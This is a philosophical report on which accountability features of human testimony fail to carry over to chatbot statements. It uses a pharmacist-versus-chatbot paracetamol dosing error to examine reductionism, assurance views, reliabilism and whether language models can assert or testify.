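# Which accountability features of human testimony fail to carry over to model testimony

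## Testimony and the ways a speaker can be held to account

Most of what people know about history, medicine or the news comes from what other people told them. Philosophers call this testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* applies the word to every case in which one person tells another something, in or out of court. People who give testimony are usually accountable for it, meaning that if the claim turns out false, the listener can ask for reasons, blame the speaker, demand compensation or insist on a correction.

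People increasingly treat large language models, the programs behind chatbots, as expert advisers on medicine and money, as Löschke noted in *Credible LLMs* (2025). This report uses "model testimony" for a model's statements of fact when someone takes them as a reason to believe. Philosophers dispute whether a model tells anyone anything in the full sense, and the term leaves that question open.

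### One false sentence from two sources

A customer buys a box of 500 mg paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets and asks the pharmacist how often she can take them. He misremembers and tells her, "You can take two every three hours." That evening she types the same question into the chatbot on the pharmacy chain's website and gets the same sentence in reply. The sentence is false, because two tablets every three hours adds up to 8 grams in 24 hours, twice the usual adult limit of 4 grams. She follows the advice and ends up in hospital.

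A pharmacist who gives a patient wrong advice can face several consequences. Under the General Pharmaceutical Council's *Keeping patients safe* (2022), guidance from the British regulator, pharmacists must tell the patient when something has gone wrong, apologise, offer a remedy if there is one, and explain the short- and long-term effects. The regulator can also investigate a pharmacist's fitness to practise. *Characteristics and risk factors of pharmacist misconduct in New Zealand* (Wang, Ram and Scahill, 2024) examines all 58 of that country's disciplinary records for pharmacists from 2004 to 2021. The tribunal censured the pharmacist in 81% of cases, imposed a fine in 36%, suspended the pharmacist in 31% and cancelled the registration in 22%. Those cases include theft and lapsed certificates, and only about a quarter involved bad dispensing, so the percentages don't show how likely each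 penalty is after a single piece of wrong advice.

Professionals can also be held financially liable for harm. *Physician and Pharmacist Liability* (Schupbach, 2021) describes a lawsuit over a prescription for 1200 mg of a drug three times a day, which the pharmacist had filled as written. The jury awarded $1 million and made the pharmacist responsible for $250,000 of it, even though a doctor had prescribed the dose. According to *Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists’ Responsibility in Professional Practice*, a 2026 review, American pharmacists must judge for themselves whether a dose would do harm, even when the prescriber has confirmed it. These are dispensing cases, and courts may treat spoken advice differently, but the complaint would still be against a named, registered person who usually has insurance.

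The customer can press a thumbs-down button or complain to the chain, but very little can happen to the chatbot, which has no licence, savings or career to lose. The people and companies behind it can face consequences, and who they are depends on how such a system is made.

### How a language model is made and released

A language model is a very large set of numbers and a procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. Engineers start with random numbers and a large collection of writing. For each passage, the training program compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. After enough adjustments, the model can continue almost any text fluently. Much of its output is true because much of what people write is true, but the training procedure doesn't check whether a passage about paracetamol,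 for example, is accurate.

Further training by reward turns this text predictor into an assistant. The model generates answers, people or programs that stand in for them score each one, and further adjustments make the high-scoring kinds of answer more common. This is the closest the process comes to praise and blame. But the scores reflect what graders liked or could check, and a grader who doesn't know the correct dose may well reward a confident wrong answer.

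The company then stops adjusting the numbers and releases them as a version. Ordinary use does not change them, so every conversation with that version starts from the same numbers. What the customer types affects only her own conversation, unless the product saves notes for later or the company uses the transcript to train a new version. If she comes back and types that the dose was wrong, she may get an apology at once, but the next customer may still get the old sentence. Companies also replace versions without changing the product name, so the version that produced the sentence in March may be gone by June.

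A chatbot may involve two organisations, the provider that makes the model and the deployer that puts it to use. In this case the deployer is the pharmacy chain, which pays the provider for access and puts its own logo on the page. When people use a provider's own app, the provider is also the deployer.

### Trusting by default or for reasons

When the customer defers to the pharmacist about the dose, she believes him without checking the grounds herself. Philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about what makes this reasonable.

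Hume argues in *Of Miracles* (1748) that we trust testimony only because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts. He thought they match because people have decent memories, incline towards the truth, and are "sensible to shame, when detected in a falsehood". Without experience of these traits, he thought, we would put no confidence in human testimony at all. His conditions for full assurance in a witness to a miracle include a reputation that leaves the witness "a great deal to lose". This early account of testimony therefore treats a speaker's accountability as part of the evidence for believing them.

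Philosophers now call this position reductionism, because it reduces the justification for believing a speaker to perception, memory and inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes it, a listener needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on further testimony. She must also have no undefeated defeaters, meaning unanswered signs that the claim is false or probably false.

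Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable. C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book revived the debate, objected that nobody could collect such evidence. If I rely on Bill to check Alice, and on Carly to check Bill, the chain either loops back or never ends. Nor does anyone have time to confirm enough of medicine or history first-hand. Local reductionists ask only for evidence about the particular speaker on the particular occasion. But even that requirement seems to leave a three-year-old with no right to believe her parents, and a traveller with no right to believe a stranger's directions.

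Thomas Reid answered Hume in 1764, in a chapter that *The Philosophy of Reid* reprints. He argued that nature gave human beings two principles that fit together, a propensity to speak the truth and a disposition to believe what others say. Even a great liar, he claimed, tells the truth a hundred times for every lie. His best argument is that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as children do, but it is strongest in the very young and weakens with experience. Anti-reductionists such as Coady accordingly hold that a listener may believe by default unless she has an undefeated defeater.

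Critics of anti-reductionism think it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines aliens who drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. Lackey argues that the finder isn't entitled to believe the report, even with no particular reason to doubt it. Some anti-reductionists reply that the finder is entitled to believe it. Others take a middle position, on which the listener needs only modest reasons if the speaker is in fact reliable.

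The notebook resembles a chatbot's output more than anything in Reid does. Reid's default made sense because the listener's readiness to believe was matched by the speaker's disposition to tell the truth. The customer is still ready to believe what he reads on a screen, but a company has to train that disposition into a chatbot. An anti-reductionist who extends the default to chatbots therefore has to argue that the training worked. Reductionists can accommodate chatbots more easily in principle, since any source whose reports match the facts can pass Hume's test. But the customer's experience is with pharmacists, not chatbots, and he expected their reports to match the facts partly because a pharmacist would be ashamed to give a false one.

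Faulkner argued in 2000 that listeners should demand more of testimony than of their own eyes, because people, unlike objects, can lie. One reply, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a speaker could in principle be a reliable robot without free choice. A machine with no will to deceive might therefore deserve more default trust than a person, but that would not protect listeners from honest error, which is what put the customer in hospital.

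Philosophers also disagree about how far deference should go. Preemptionists hold that an expert's word replaces whatever reasons the listener already had, while on the total evidence view it merely joins them. Löschke argues that AI advice calls for the total evidence view, whatever one thinks about human experts, because only that keeps people in meaningful control. For a customer with no reasons of her own about paracetamol the two views come to nearly the same thing. (Defenders of the assurance view would add that a speaker who takes responsibility for a claim gives a reason to believe it that isn't evidence at all.)

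### Choosing between experts

Suppose that before taking anything the customer rings a second pharmacy and hears that eight tablets a day is the limit. The two pharmacies now disagree, and she knows no pharmacology. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably believe one putative expert over another while remaining a novice. Default trust doesn't help her, since she cannot be entitled to believe both. Working out the pharmacology herself doesn't help either, because, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) points out, experts have an advantage from training that a novice by definition lacks. She therefore has to judge the sources, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), interests and biases, and track records.

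Experts' arguments give a novice limited help, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only experts can tell whether they are true. A novice can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, and take that as a sign of expertise. Goldman treats speed and smoothness as a much weaker sign, because coached witnesses have both. In a chatbot, they are almost useless as a sign of expertise, because its text comes out just as smoothly when it is wrong.

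Agreement looks stronger, and Goldman shows with some probability theory when it isn't. Let H be the disputed claim and X an expert who believes it. X's belief should move the novice according to the ratio

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false).

If a second expert Y agrees, she multiplies this by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

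Suppose two experts, X and Y, each endorse 90% of true claims of this kind and 30% of false ones. X's endorsement is then three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false, which takes a novice from even odds to 75% confidence. If Y reached the same view independently, the ratio becomes 9 and the novice's confidence rises to 90%. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y would agree with X whether the claim was true or false, so the novice's confidence stays at 75%. It also stays there if Y goes along with X only 80% of the time, provided that rate is the same whether or not X is right.

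Asking the same chatbot again in a new window is much like consulting the disciple, since the same model produces both answers. Even agreement between the pharmacist and the chatbot may mean little if both answers derive from the same bad reference work. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2006) rejects Goldman's general principle and says that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, though he agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea.

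A credential records the judgment of people who were able to assess the speaker. The pharmacist's registration is one, and the chatbot in the case has no equivalent. A speaker's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. The chatbot has no financial interests of its own, but its provider and deployer do, including the deployer's interest in selling tablets.

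Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't mark an expert's past answers if doing so takes expertise, but Goldman points out that anyone can check some claims later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street will be able to see. Likewise, a novice can watch a broken air conditioner start working again. In practice, though, a juror can't go out and compile the records of the witnesses in front of her, and a customer at a counter is hardly more able to do so.

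### What accountability does for a listener

Goldman's list, which he does not claim is complete, does not include accountability, but several of its entries involve it. A licence that a regulator can cancel is stronger evidence than a certificate for life, and a speaker with something to lose has an interest in being right. Accountability can also encourage biased testimony. Goldman's example is an expert who regularly testifies for the defence and whose reputation with the people who hire her depends on strong testimony for their side.

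Four forms of accountability matter most for comparing the pharmacist with the chatbot. Reputation is what others expect of a source because of its past conduct, and it has consequences the source cares about. Liability is a legal duty to stop a harmful false statement or compensate for it. Sincerity is saying only what one believes. Retraction is withdrawing an assertion, which ends the speaker's commitment to it and other people's right to rely on it.

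Each of these features may do up to three jobs: make the speaker careful beforehand, show the listener whom to believe, and repair the damage afterwards. A feature can easily do one job without doing the others. Liability can make the pharmacist check the dose and can cover the hospital bill, but it does little to help the customer at the counter decide whom to believe if she has no idea whom she could sue. Retraction mostly repairs damage, though later listeners can also learn something about a speaker from a habit of prompt corrections. The pharmacist in the case was sincere, but sincerity rules out only lies, not mistakes.

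The threat of sanctions can encourage care beforehand but get in the way of repair afterwards. *Medication safety in community pharmacy* (Phipps, Noyce and colleagues, 2009) analysed ten focus groups with 67 pharmacy staff in the north-west of England. Fear of court, or of being struck off by the regulator, emerged as a key driver of safe practice. One participant said "you have a lot to lose as a pharmacist", which is close to Hume's wording. These are self-reports, and the study did not measure whether the fear prevents errors. But the same groups described how blame kept people from reporting mistakes, and some participants did not want to involve patients in safety matters in case the patients lost confidence in them.

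The General Pharmaceutical Council tries to ease this problem. In its guidance, it assures pharmacists that an apology is not an admission of legal liability and that a disciplinary committee may count it in their favour, as evidence of insight. But it also says its committees "take very seriously" deliberate steps to avoid being candid with a patient.

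## Assurance and reliability as reasons to believe a speaker

A pharmacist is answerable for what he tells a customer about a dose, and he is usually right about doses. Either fact could make it reasonable to believe him. With pharmacists it hardly matters which, because the two nearly always occur together. But a chatbot could be usually right and answerable to nobody, and then it matters whether being usually right is enough reason to believe it.

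Defenders of the assurance view think users would lack a reason for belief that no evidence can replace. Testimonial reliabilists think a belief based on testimony is justified when the processes that produce it are reliable. For them, accountability matters only if it makes speakers more accurate or helps listeners identify the accurate ones.

### Telling as taking responsibility

Defenders of the assurance view often compare telling with promising. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, starts from J. L. Austin's remark that someone who says "I know" too lightly may be responsible for getting the listener into trouble. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) develops an idea from a 1986 paper by Angus Ross, that telling gives the listener a reason essentially different in kind from ordinary evidence. The argument is roughly this:

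1. Telling is a free act. The speaker could have kept quiet or said something else.
2. When people learn that someone deliberately produced a piece of evidence to make them believe something, they stop trusting it as evidence.
3. Speakers produce their words deliberately, to influence what listeners believe, and yet it is often reasonable to believe them.
4. So the reason a speaker gives must be something other than evidence, namely the speaker's acceptance of responsibility for the truth of the claim.

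Freedom matters here because people can only take on a responsibility consciously. Lawlor (2019), in *Telling as Joint Action*, quotes a passage from Moran's *The Exchange of Words* (2018) in which a person who blurts something out has still told someone something. If electrical stimulation of the brain had produced the same words, a listener might learn something from them, but she wouldn't have to assume that the person understood them or meant to give anyone a reason.

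Moran's examples of doctored evidence are a footprint and a cigarette butt in an ashtray. A detective who learns that someone left the butt for her to find will treat it as tainted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example from Kant. A man with no plan to leave packs a suitcase in front of you so that you will think he is going. He gives you misleading evidence without inviting you to take his word for anything.

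On the assurance view, a speaker can say whatever he likes, so the listener depends on his willingness to stand behind what he says. All testimony is, on this view, like a barometer set by hand. Guests at a hotel can use a barometer to judge the weather as long as air pressure moves the needle. If a guest learns that the manager sets it by hand every morning, the needle shows her only where he chose to put it. But if he tells her, "That's today's pressure, and you can hold me to it", she again has a reason to believe the reading.

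Graham (2020), in *Critical Review of Richard Moran's The Exchange of Words*, denies that deliberately produced evidence is always suspect. We distrust the cigarette butt because we imagine someone planting it to mislead, perhaps to frame an innocent man. Graham contrasts this with a believer who thinks God deliberately produced all the evidence for the laws of nature so that people could read his thoughts, and who therefore has no reason to call that evidence fraudulent. Likewise, if the hotel manager sets the needle by hand each morning to match a better instrument on the roof, its reading is excellent evidence for any guest who knows this, whether or not the manager offers to answer for it.

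Graham's objection seems right to me, and it leaves a gap in the argument above, since speech might just be honest, deliberate evidence. Assurance theorists have another argument that doesn't rely on doctored evidence. They argue that an assurance isn't evidence because you can't assure anyone of anything by accident, whereas a fingerprint in an ice cream shop is evidence that you were there whether or not you meant to leave it. This is also too quick, since nobody signs a contract by accident either, and a signature is still good evidence that the person agreed. Graham adds that many philosophers use "reason" and "evidence" interchangeably, in which case an assurance is a distinctive kind of evidence.

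### What an assurance gives the listener

Hinchman distinguishes telling someone something from asserting it in their presence. On his analysis, a speaker tells a listener something when the listener recognises that the speaker, in asserting it, intends this recognition to give the listener a right to believe it. The right is prima facie, so other information can defeat it. To gain the right, the listener also has to accept the speaker's invitation to trust them.

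He supports this with an example. If S tells A that it's noon and A doesn't treat her saying so as any reason to believe it, S can reasonably feel slighted, unless A only doubts her watch. Someone who overhears the remark and ignores it hasn't slighted anybody. Speakers can also withdraw the invitation while standing by the claim. A pharmacist who says "Every three hours, but don't take my word for it, read the leaflet" has still made a claim, but he has referred the customer to the leaflet for her reason to believe it.

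A listener who has accepted an assurance can also pass challenges back to the speaker. If the customer's sister doubts the dose, the customer can say that the pharmacist told her, and the pharmacist then has to justify it. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, calls this epistemic buck-passing and treats it as one of the main arguments for the assurance view. If testimony were only evidence that the customer had weighed for herself, it would be hard to see why the pharmacist should have to defend her belief.

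According to Nickel, the right to pass the buck makes a claim more likely to be true because speakers know listeners may demand their reasons, so they try to say only what they can support, and listeners can work this out. Graham reconstructs Moran's reasoning similarly: the speaker wouldn't have given me a right to complain unless he had good grounds. Both explanations are plausible, but a reliabilist can accept them too, because they make the assurance look a lot like evidence. The listener infers from the speaker's situation that the speaker is probably right, much as Hume inferred it from a witness's fear of shame.

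### The eavesdropper

Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, concerns an eavesdropper. Your friend tells you the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. The friend doesn't know she is there and has assured her of nothing. Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging testimony, and neither of you has any reason for doubt. You both believe the shop is open. It is hard to see how your belief is better justified than hers, so the assurance seems to have added no justification.

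Hinchman accepts that you and Evelyn have different kinds of reason. She has to reason from your friend's trustworthiness to the truth of the claim, as she would with any other sign of what your friend believes, whereas you can simply trust your friend. This explains how the two of you come to the belief differently, but it doesn't show that your way is any better.

A more promising reply, which Nickel draws from Hinchman's later work, is that speakers fit their assurances to the person they are addressing. Henrik, who has recently had food poisoning, asks Serena whether some leftovers are still edible. If he had a device that read her brain waves, he would learn only that she considers them edible by her own standards. When she assures him that they are, she takes responsibility for meeting his standards too. Similarly, a pharmacist who can see that he is talking to a healthy adult states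 the dose for one, and a father who overhears it while buying medicine for his child could make a serious mistake. This gives the person addressed an advantage over an overhearer, but not in Lackey's case if you and Evelyn need the same thing from the answer.

According to Graham, Moran's own answer is that you and Evelyn get the same reason to believe. Only you have the right to complain if the shop is shut, but Evelyn knows that you have it. Graham compares this to a speed limit. Only the police can enforce it, but every driver can expect other drivers to keep roughly within it because the police are there. The comparison explains how Evelyn can share your reason. It also suggests that this reason is evidence, since a driver who relies on other people's fear of a fine is making an ordinary prediction about their behaviour.

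There is some dispute about whether eavesdroppers lack the right to complain. Nickel mentions a 2015 study by John Turri that found some evidence that people don't ordinarily let eavesdroppers refer challenges to their beliefs back to the speaker. He suggests that privacy could explain this, because demanding reasons from someone who wasn't talking to you is intrusive, however good your grounds for believing them.

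### Why the speaker must also be competent

One worry is that anyone can accept responsibility for nonsense. Schmitt's *The Assurance View of Testimony* sets out Moran's two-step reply. The assurance makes the speaker's words a reason to believe, but whether it is a good reason depends on background conditions, including the speaker's sincerity and "his having discharged his epistemic responsibilities". The pharmacist who misremembered the dose was sincere, so on Moran's account, whether the reason was good depends on whether he should have looked the dose up. If he should have, he gave the customer a reason to believe him, but a bad one.

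Hinchman has a similar condition. He thinks a listener needs no positive evidence that the speaker is reliable, but trusting the speaker is reasonable only if the speaker is in fact trustworthy on the subject and there is no evidence to the contrary that the listener ought to have.

These conditions make the view more believable but weaken the comparison with promising. Schmitt points out that if I promise to weed your garden, you have a good reason to rely on me even if I was irresponsible to promise, because I'm still bound. But if I irresponsibly assure you that it rained in Portland, you don't have a good reason to believe it, because my assurance has no effect on whether it rained. He also notes that a half-hearted promise binds as firmly as an emphatic one, while a more confident assurance gives a better reason to believe, other things being equal.

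If a speaker must be competent as well as give an assurance, critics can ask what the assurance adds. Moran answers that competence has no bearing on a string of words until a speaker uses them to assert something. Schmitt replies that a plain assertion, without an assurance, might be enough to make competence relevant.

Nickel uses the case of Diederik Stapel to raise a further problem. Stapel was a Dutch social psychologist and dean who was found in 2011 to have based much of his work on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students who had no part in the fraud had believed him without making checks that would have exposed it. He was highly trained, journals had vetted his work, and he had a reputation to defend. On the assurance view, their trust seems appropriate. Nickel thinks that listeners should make substantial independent checks where standards are high, as in science, and that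 assurance would then play a much smaller role.

### Testimonial reliabilism

For a reliabilist, Stapel's colleagues went wrong because the process that produced his claims was unreliable, however respectable it looked. Testimony involves two processes, one that leads the speaker to say something and one that leads the listener to accept or reject it. Reliabilists disagree about whether both count. In a pair of cases from Sanford Goldberg, Fred tells Wilma that Barney has been at a stonecutters' conference all day. In the first case, Fred knows this. In the second, he has made it up, and it happens to be true. Wilma listens equally carefully both times, but she seems to gain knowledge only in the first case. Goldberg concludes that the speaker's process has to count.

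Testimony can be reliable even if the speaker doesn't believe what she says. Lackey imagines Stella, a creationist teacher who has read the textbooks on evolution but can't accept them because of her religious commitments. In a biology lesson she tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and the children believe her. Lackey argues that the children now know this, although Stella doesn't, because she doesn't believe it. The case is a counterexample to what many philosophers had held, that testimony can only pass on knowledge the speaker already has.

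Stella is less of a problem for the assurance view than she may seem. According to Graham, Moran recognises two kinds of sincerity, believing the claim and actually having the justification one claims to have, and the second is what matters to the listener. Stella has the textbook evidence even though it doesn't persuade her. She is also accountable, since parents can complain about her lessons and a school can dismiss her, which may be why a teacher with her beliefs would stick to the textbook. The case therefore shows that listeners can do without the speaker's belief, but not that they can do without someone being responsible.

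Reliabilism also has problems. Suppose Rebecca, who is reliable, tells you that traffic is bad on one motorway, and Umar, who isn't, tells you that another is clear. For all you know, they are equally good sources. A reliabilist who makes justification depend partly on the speaker's reliability has to say that you are justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, which seems odd. Lackey's own view avoids some of this by requiring both a reliable speaker and some evidence on the listener's part.

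It can also be unclear which process to assess. Hinchman asks whether the relevant subject for a memory is what I had for breakfast or everything I did in the past 24 hours, though he doesn't think the answer matters much there. It could matter a great deal with a chatbot. Suppose one answers 98% of questions about medicines correctly but only 60% of questions about how often to take them. The customer's belief about how often to take her tablets then comes from a reliable process if we assess the chatbot on medicines in general, but from an unreliable one if we assess it on dosing frequency.

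### What a source without responsibility lacks

Suppose the pharmacy chain replaces its chatbot with one that gives the right dose 99 times in 100, exactly as often as its pharmacists do. A customer who knows neither rate asks the chatbot or a pharmacist and gets a correct answer. A reliabilist who looks only at the processes will say that her belief is equally justified either way. Lackey would want her to have some evidence in both cases, and she may well have more about pharmacists. Hinchman's view separates the cases most sharply, because the pharmacist invites her trust and she can therefore believe him without evidence of his reliability. If nobody vouches for the chatbot's answer, she can only treat it as what Hinchman calls a "truth-gauge", and she would need to know something about its accuracy to do that.

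Hinchman's theory may offer a way around this. He thinks memory and perception, if reliable, justify beliefs without evidence of their reliability, even though neither invites anyone's trust. Someone who consults a chatbot all day might come to rely on it in the same way. However, a person's memory is her own, and Hinchman says she remains answerable for trusting it. A chatbot is a less natural candidate for this kind of reliance because a company can replace it overnight.

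Eavesdropping may be a closer comparison. A language model learns from text in which people told things to other people, and some of those writers stood behind what they wrote. A user who reads the model's answer is a little like Evelyn, but Evelyn heard one identifiable person and knew who could complain. Training mixes millions of writers together, so even Moran's generous treatment of eavesdroppers doesn't obviously extend to the user. This all assumes that the model can't give assurances itself, which is also why some philosophers deny that machines can testify.

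If the assurance view is right, a source without responsibility can't give one kind of reason for belief, however accurate it is. Even a model with a perfect record would give the customer only evidence, as a barometer does. Only someone who accepted responsibility for the model's answers, such as the pharmacy chain, could give her the kind of reason the pharmacist gives her. If reliabilism is right, the model lacks only something that tends to make human speakers accurate and helps listeners recognise the accurate ones. Better training could make the model accurate, and published error rates or well-calibrated confidence could help listeners judge its accuracy. This dispute therefore determines whether a good track record could fully replace accountability, and whether a human who vouches for a model adds anything beyond more evidence. It doesn't affect whether reputation and the threat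 of a lawsuit make speakers more careful, or the need for someone to pay the hospital bill.

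## Assertion and being answerable for it

A chatbot could assure the customer of a dose only if it could make assertions. An assertion is a speech act that presents something as true and commits the speaker to it. Chatbots produce sentences that look like assertions, and Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that they also behave much like people who make them. When challenged, a chatbot will usually defend or explain what it wrote. It mostly avoids contradicting itself soon afterwards, and it withdraws a claim if shown that it had no support for it. The pharmacist does all of this too, but he also has to answer for the dose. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot could ever be answerable in this way.

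### Two conditions for assertion

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it, meaning they can penalize it for a bad assertion.

An output has a descriptive function if its job is to be true or informative. Butlin and Viebahn think that a model trained only to predict text fails this condition, because its outputs may have no job beyond being probable. If most people online wrote that sixteen paracetamol tablets a day was safe, a text predictor that wrote the same would be working perfectly. Further training can change this, and they give two chatbots as examples. *LaMDA* (2022) describes how Google's engineers tuned one with annotated data and access to outside sources to improve the factual grounding of its answers. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents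 via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind trained the other, Sparrow, on human feedback to be more helpful, correct and harmless. When engineers keep adjusting a model until its answers are correct, being correct has plausibly become the job of those answers.

The sanction condition comes from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. Two people pushing carved pieces around a board aren't playing chess unless the rules of chess apply to them, and on this view a speaker isn't asserting unless the norms of assertion apply to the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think they apply only to a speaker whom others can sanction. The sanction needn't be a fine or a lawsuit, since being believed less is enough. As Williams and Bayne set out the condition, it has three parts:

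- listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility;
- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

The pharmacist meets all three conditions. His customers remember bad advice, he knows they do, and he would hate to lose their trust. Users can also track how often a chatbot is right, and Butlin and Viebahn accept that training on human ratings might make a model sensitive to such judgments. But they deny that losing credibility is bad for it. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes them as writing that "such systems do not have interests of their own". They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have interests, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

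### Whether training by reward punishes falsehood

An obvious objection is that engineers already punish models for false answers. Suppose a model gives the dangerous paracetamol dose in 30 out of 100 attempts before training by reward, and in 2 out of 100 afterwards. Engineers have tracked its errors, and it has improved in response by more than most pharmacists would after a reprimand.

Butlin and Viebahn answer with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Users track its accuracy and it responds to their reports, yet it seems absurd to say that it asserts that the temperature is 20 degrees, or that pressing the button punishes it. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that a system can respond to correction without anyone being able to sanction it.

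The example shows that correction and punishment are different. It is less clear that a lack of interests stops the thermometer from asserting, because the thermometer also lacks so much else. Williams and Bayne note that it can't defend or explain its readings, doesn't switch between stating, asking and pretending, and doesn't understand its outputs in any robust sense. They think that if we imagine adding these abilities, it becomes harder to be sure that the thermometer isn't doing something like asserting. They also point out that losing credibility isn't bad for toddlers in any robust sense, although toddlers learn from being told "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros".

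Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that the sanction come from the agents a speaker interacts with offers a better reply to the objection. The graders who scored the model aren't the people it advises, and a customer's thumbs-down doesn't affect the version that misled her. A customer misled by the pharmacist, by contrast, can stop believing him and tell her neighbours to do the same, and he will feel the loss himself.

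Sanctions also work because people anticipate them. When the pharmacist is asked about a drug that came out last week, he looks it up because he knows he could be punished for a mistake, even though nobody has ever reprimanded him over that drug. Rewards change a model only through answers that someone has already scored. A model rewarded for admitting ignorance about many drugs can also learn to admit it about a new one, but that care comes from grading done months ago, not from anything the customer could do to the model.

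Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, draws a broader contrast between this kind of training and how people learn a language. Children learn by taking part in a practice in which others correct and sanction them, and they come to treat its norms as norms. Models, on Sambrotta's account, acquire only statistical associations. How much this matters to the customer depends on whether reliabilists or defenders of the assurance view are right. A reliabilist can accept a source that has no interests, as long as correcting it works. On the assurance view, a speaker offers to answer to the listener, and it is hard to see what a chatbot would be offering if nothing that followed could matter to it.

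### The testimony gap

It is widely accepted that machines can't be morally responsible for anything. When an algorithm does harm, we blame the people who designed it, bought it or should have supervised it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that anyone who accepts this should also accept that machines can't testify. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Asserting a claim is an action, and whoever asserts it is responsible for it.
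2. Only a moral agent can bear that responsibility.
3. Machines aren't moral agents.
4. So machines can't assert anything, and therefore can't testify.
5. So a machine's output, taken by itself, gives nobody a reason for belief or action.

The first step of the argument comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that making a claim means taking on commitments. If you say that something is pure copper, you ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium, and you owe people reasons if they challenge you. The commitments extend to what you do. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire but has no thought of grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child hasn't grasped what the words mean. Adults who make bad claims may face criticism, exclusion from later discussions, or even formal punishment for malpractice.

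Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines aren't moral agents because, to hold something responsible, we must be able to make sense of its feeling remorse and of our punishing it. We tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices, and they ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this argument is controversial, but say that any other argument for the same conclusion would serve them equally well.

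The second step deserves more scrutiny because being responsible for a claim could mean having to give reasons for it or being a fit target for blame. The copper example is about giving reasons, and a chatbot can do quite well at that. Sparrow and Flenady grant that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured and can't also be green. But they say it can't stop when a light turns red, or be held responsible if it fails to stop. The inability to stop looks temporary, since Williams and Bayne note that some conversational systems already have bodies and can act on their surroundings. That leaves blame, so Sparrow and Flenady need to show that nobody can really give reasons for a claim without also being open to blame for it.

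The paracetamol case offers them some support. If the customer shows the pharmacist the leaflet and he can't defend what he told her, she has a grievance against him. If she types the leaflet's limit into the chatbot, she may get a better apology than the pharmacist's, but she has no grievance against the chatbot that anyone would recognise. This shows only that a chatbot can't do everything that answering for a claim involves. Its sentence may still be a reason to believe what it says.

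### Brandom's parrot

Sparrow and Flenady defend that stronger conclusion with another of Brandom's examples. Someone has trained a parrot to squawk "That is red!" reliably at red things. A person who said the same words would be committed to the thing being coloured and not green. The parrot has no such commitments, so Brandom says it works at most as a measuring instrument, which labels things without describing them. Sparrow and Flenady think that AI outputs, like the squawks, may match the facts but have no conceptual content, and that they are "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for the machine.

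Brandom still allows you to infer from the squawk that the parrot can see something red, because squawks and red things reliably go together. If you know the bird's record and hear it squawk in the next room, you have good reason to believe that something red is in there, much as a guest has good reason to rely on a working barometer. Sparrow and Flenady accept that someone may watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs track the facts, and form beliefs on that basis, but they insist that this person is responsible for doing so. Their claim then seems to be that an output gives no reason for belief until somebody has judged the machine to be reliable. This is much more plausible, but it hardly sets machines apart, since reductionists say something similar about human speakers.

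Brandom sees a further difference between the parrot and a human speaker. When a person tells you that something is red, you can use what he said as a premise in your own reasoning. When the parrot squawks, you can reason only from the fact that it squawked. A chatbot is not clearly like the parrot in this respect. The parrot has only one sentence, so you can observe what conditions accompany it. A chatbot may write a sentence that nobody has seen before, so the customer can't check what conditions accompanied it in the past. She has to read it as ordinary English and rely on a general match between what the chatbot's sentences mean and how things are. If the sentence gives a dose of two tablets every three hours, she can work out that this makes sixteen a day. She is then using the content as a premise, even though nobody has made a commitment to it.

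Small children are also a problem for the strong claim. Williams and Bayne describe a toddler who, asked what she did today, answers "zoo!" Nobody would hold her morally responsible for its accuracy, but her parent has learnt where she went. Sparrow and Flenady could say that the parent is only relying on a correlation, as with the parrot, but if so, relying on a correlation is a good way to learn from what somebody says.

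### What a speaker owes a listener

Löhr focuses on what a speaker owes the listener, which he calls a directed commitment. If I tell you the bank opens on Sundays, I owe you, in particular, a true claim and good grounds for making it. The whole community can hold a drunk driver to account, but normally only you can demand an apology from me if I was wrong about the bank. Moran similarly holds that only the person addressed acquires a right to complain.

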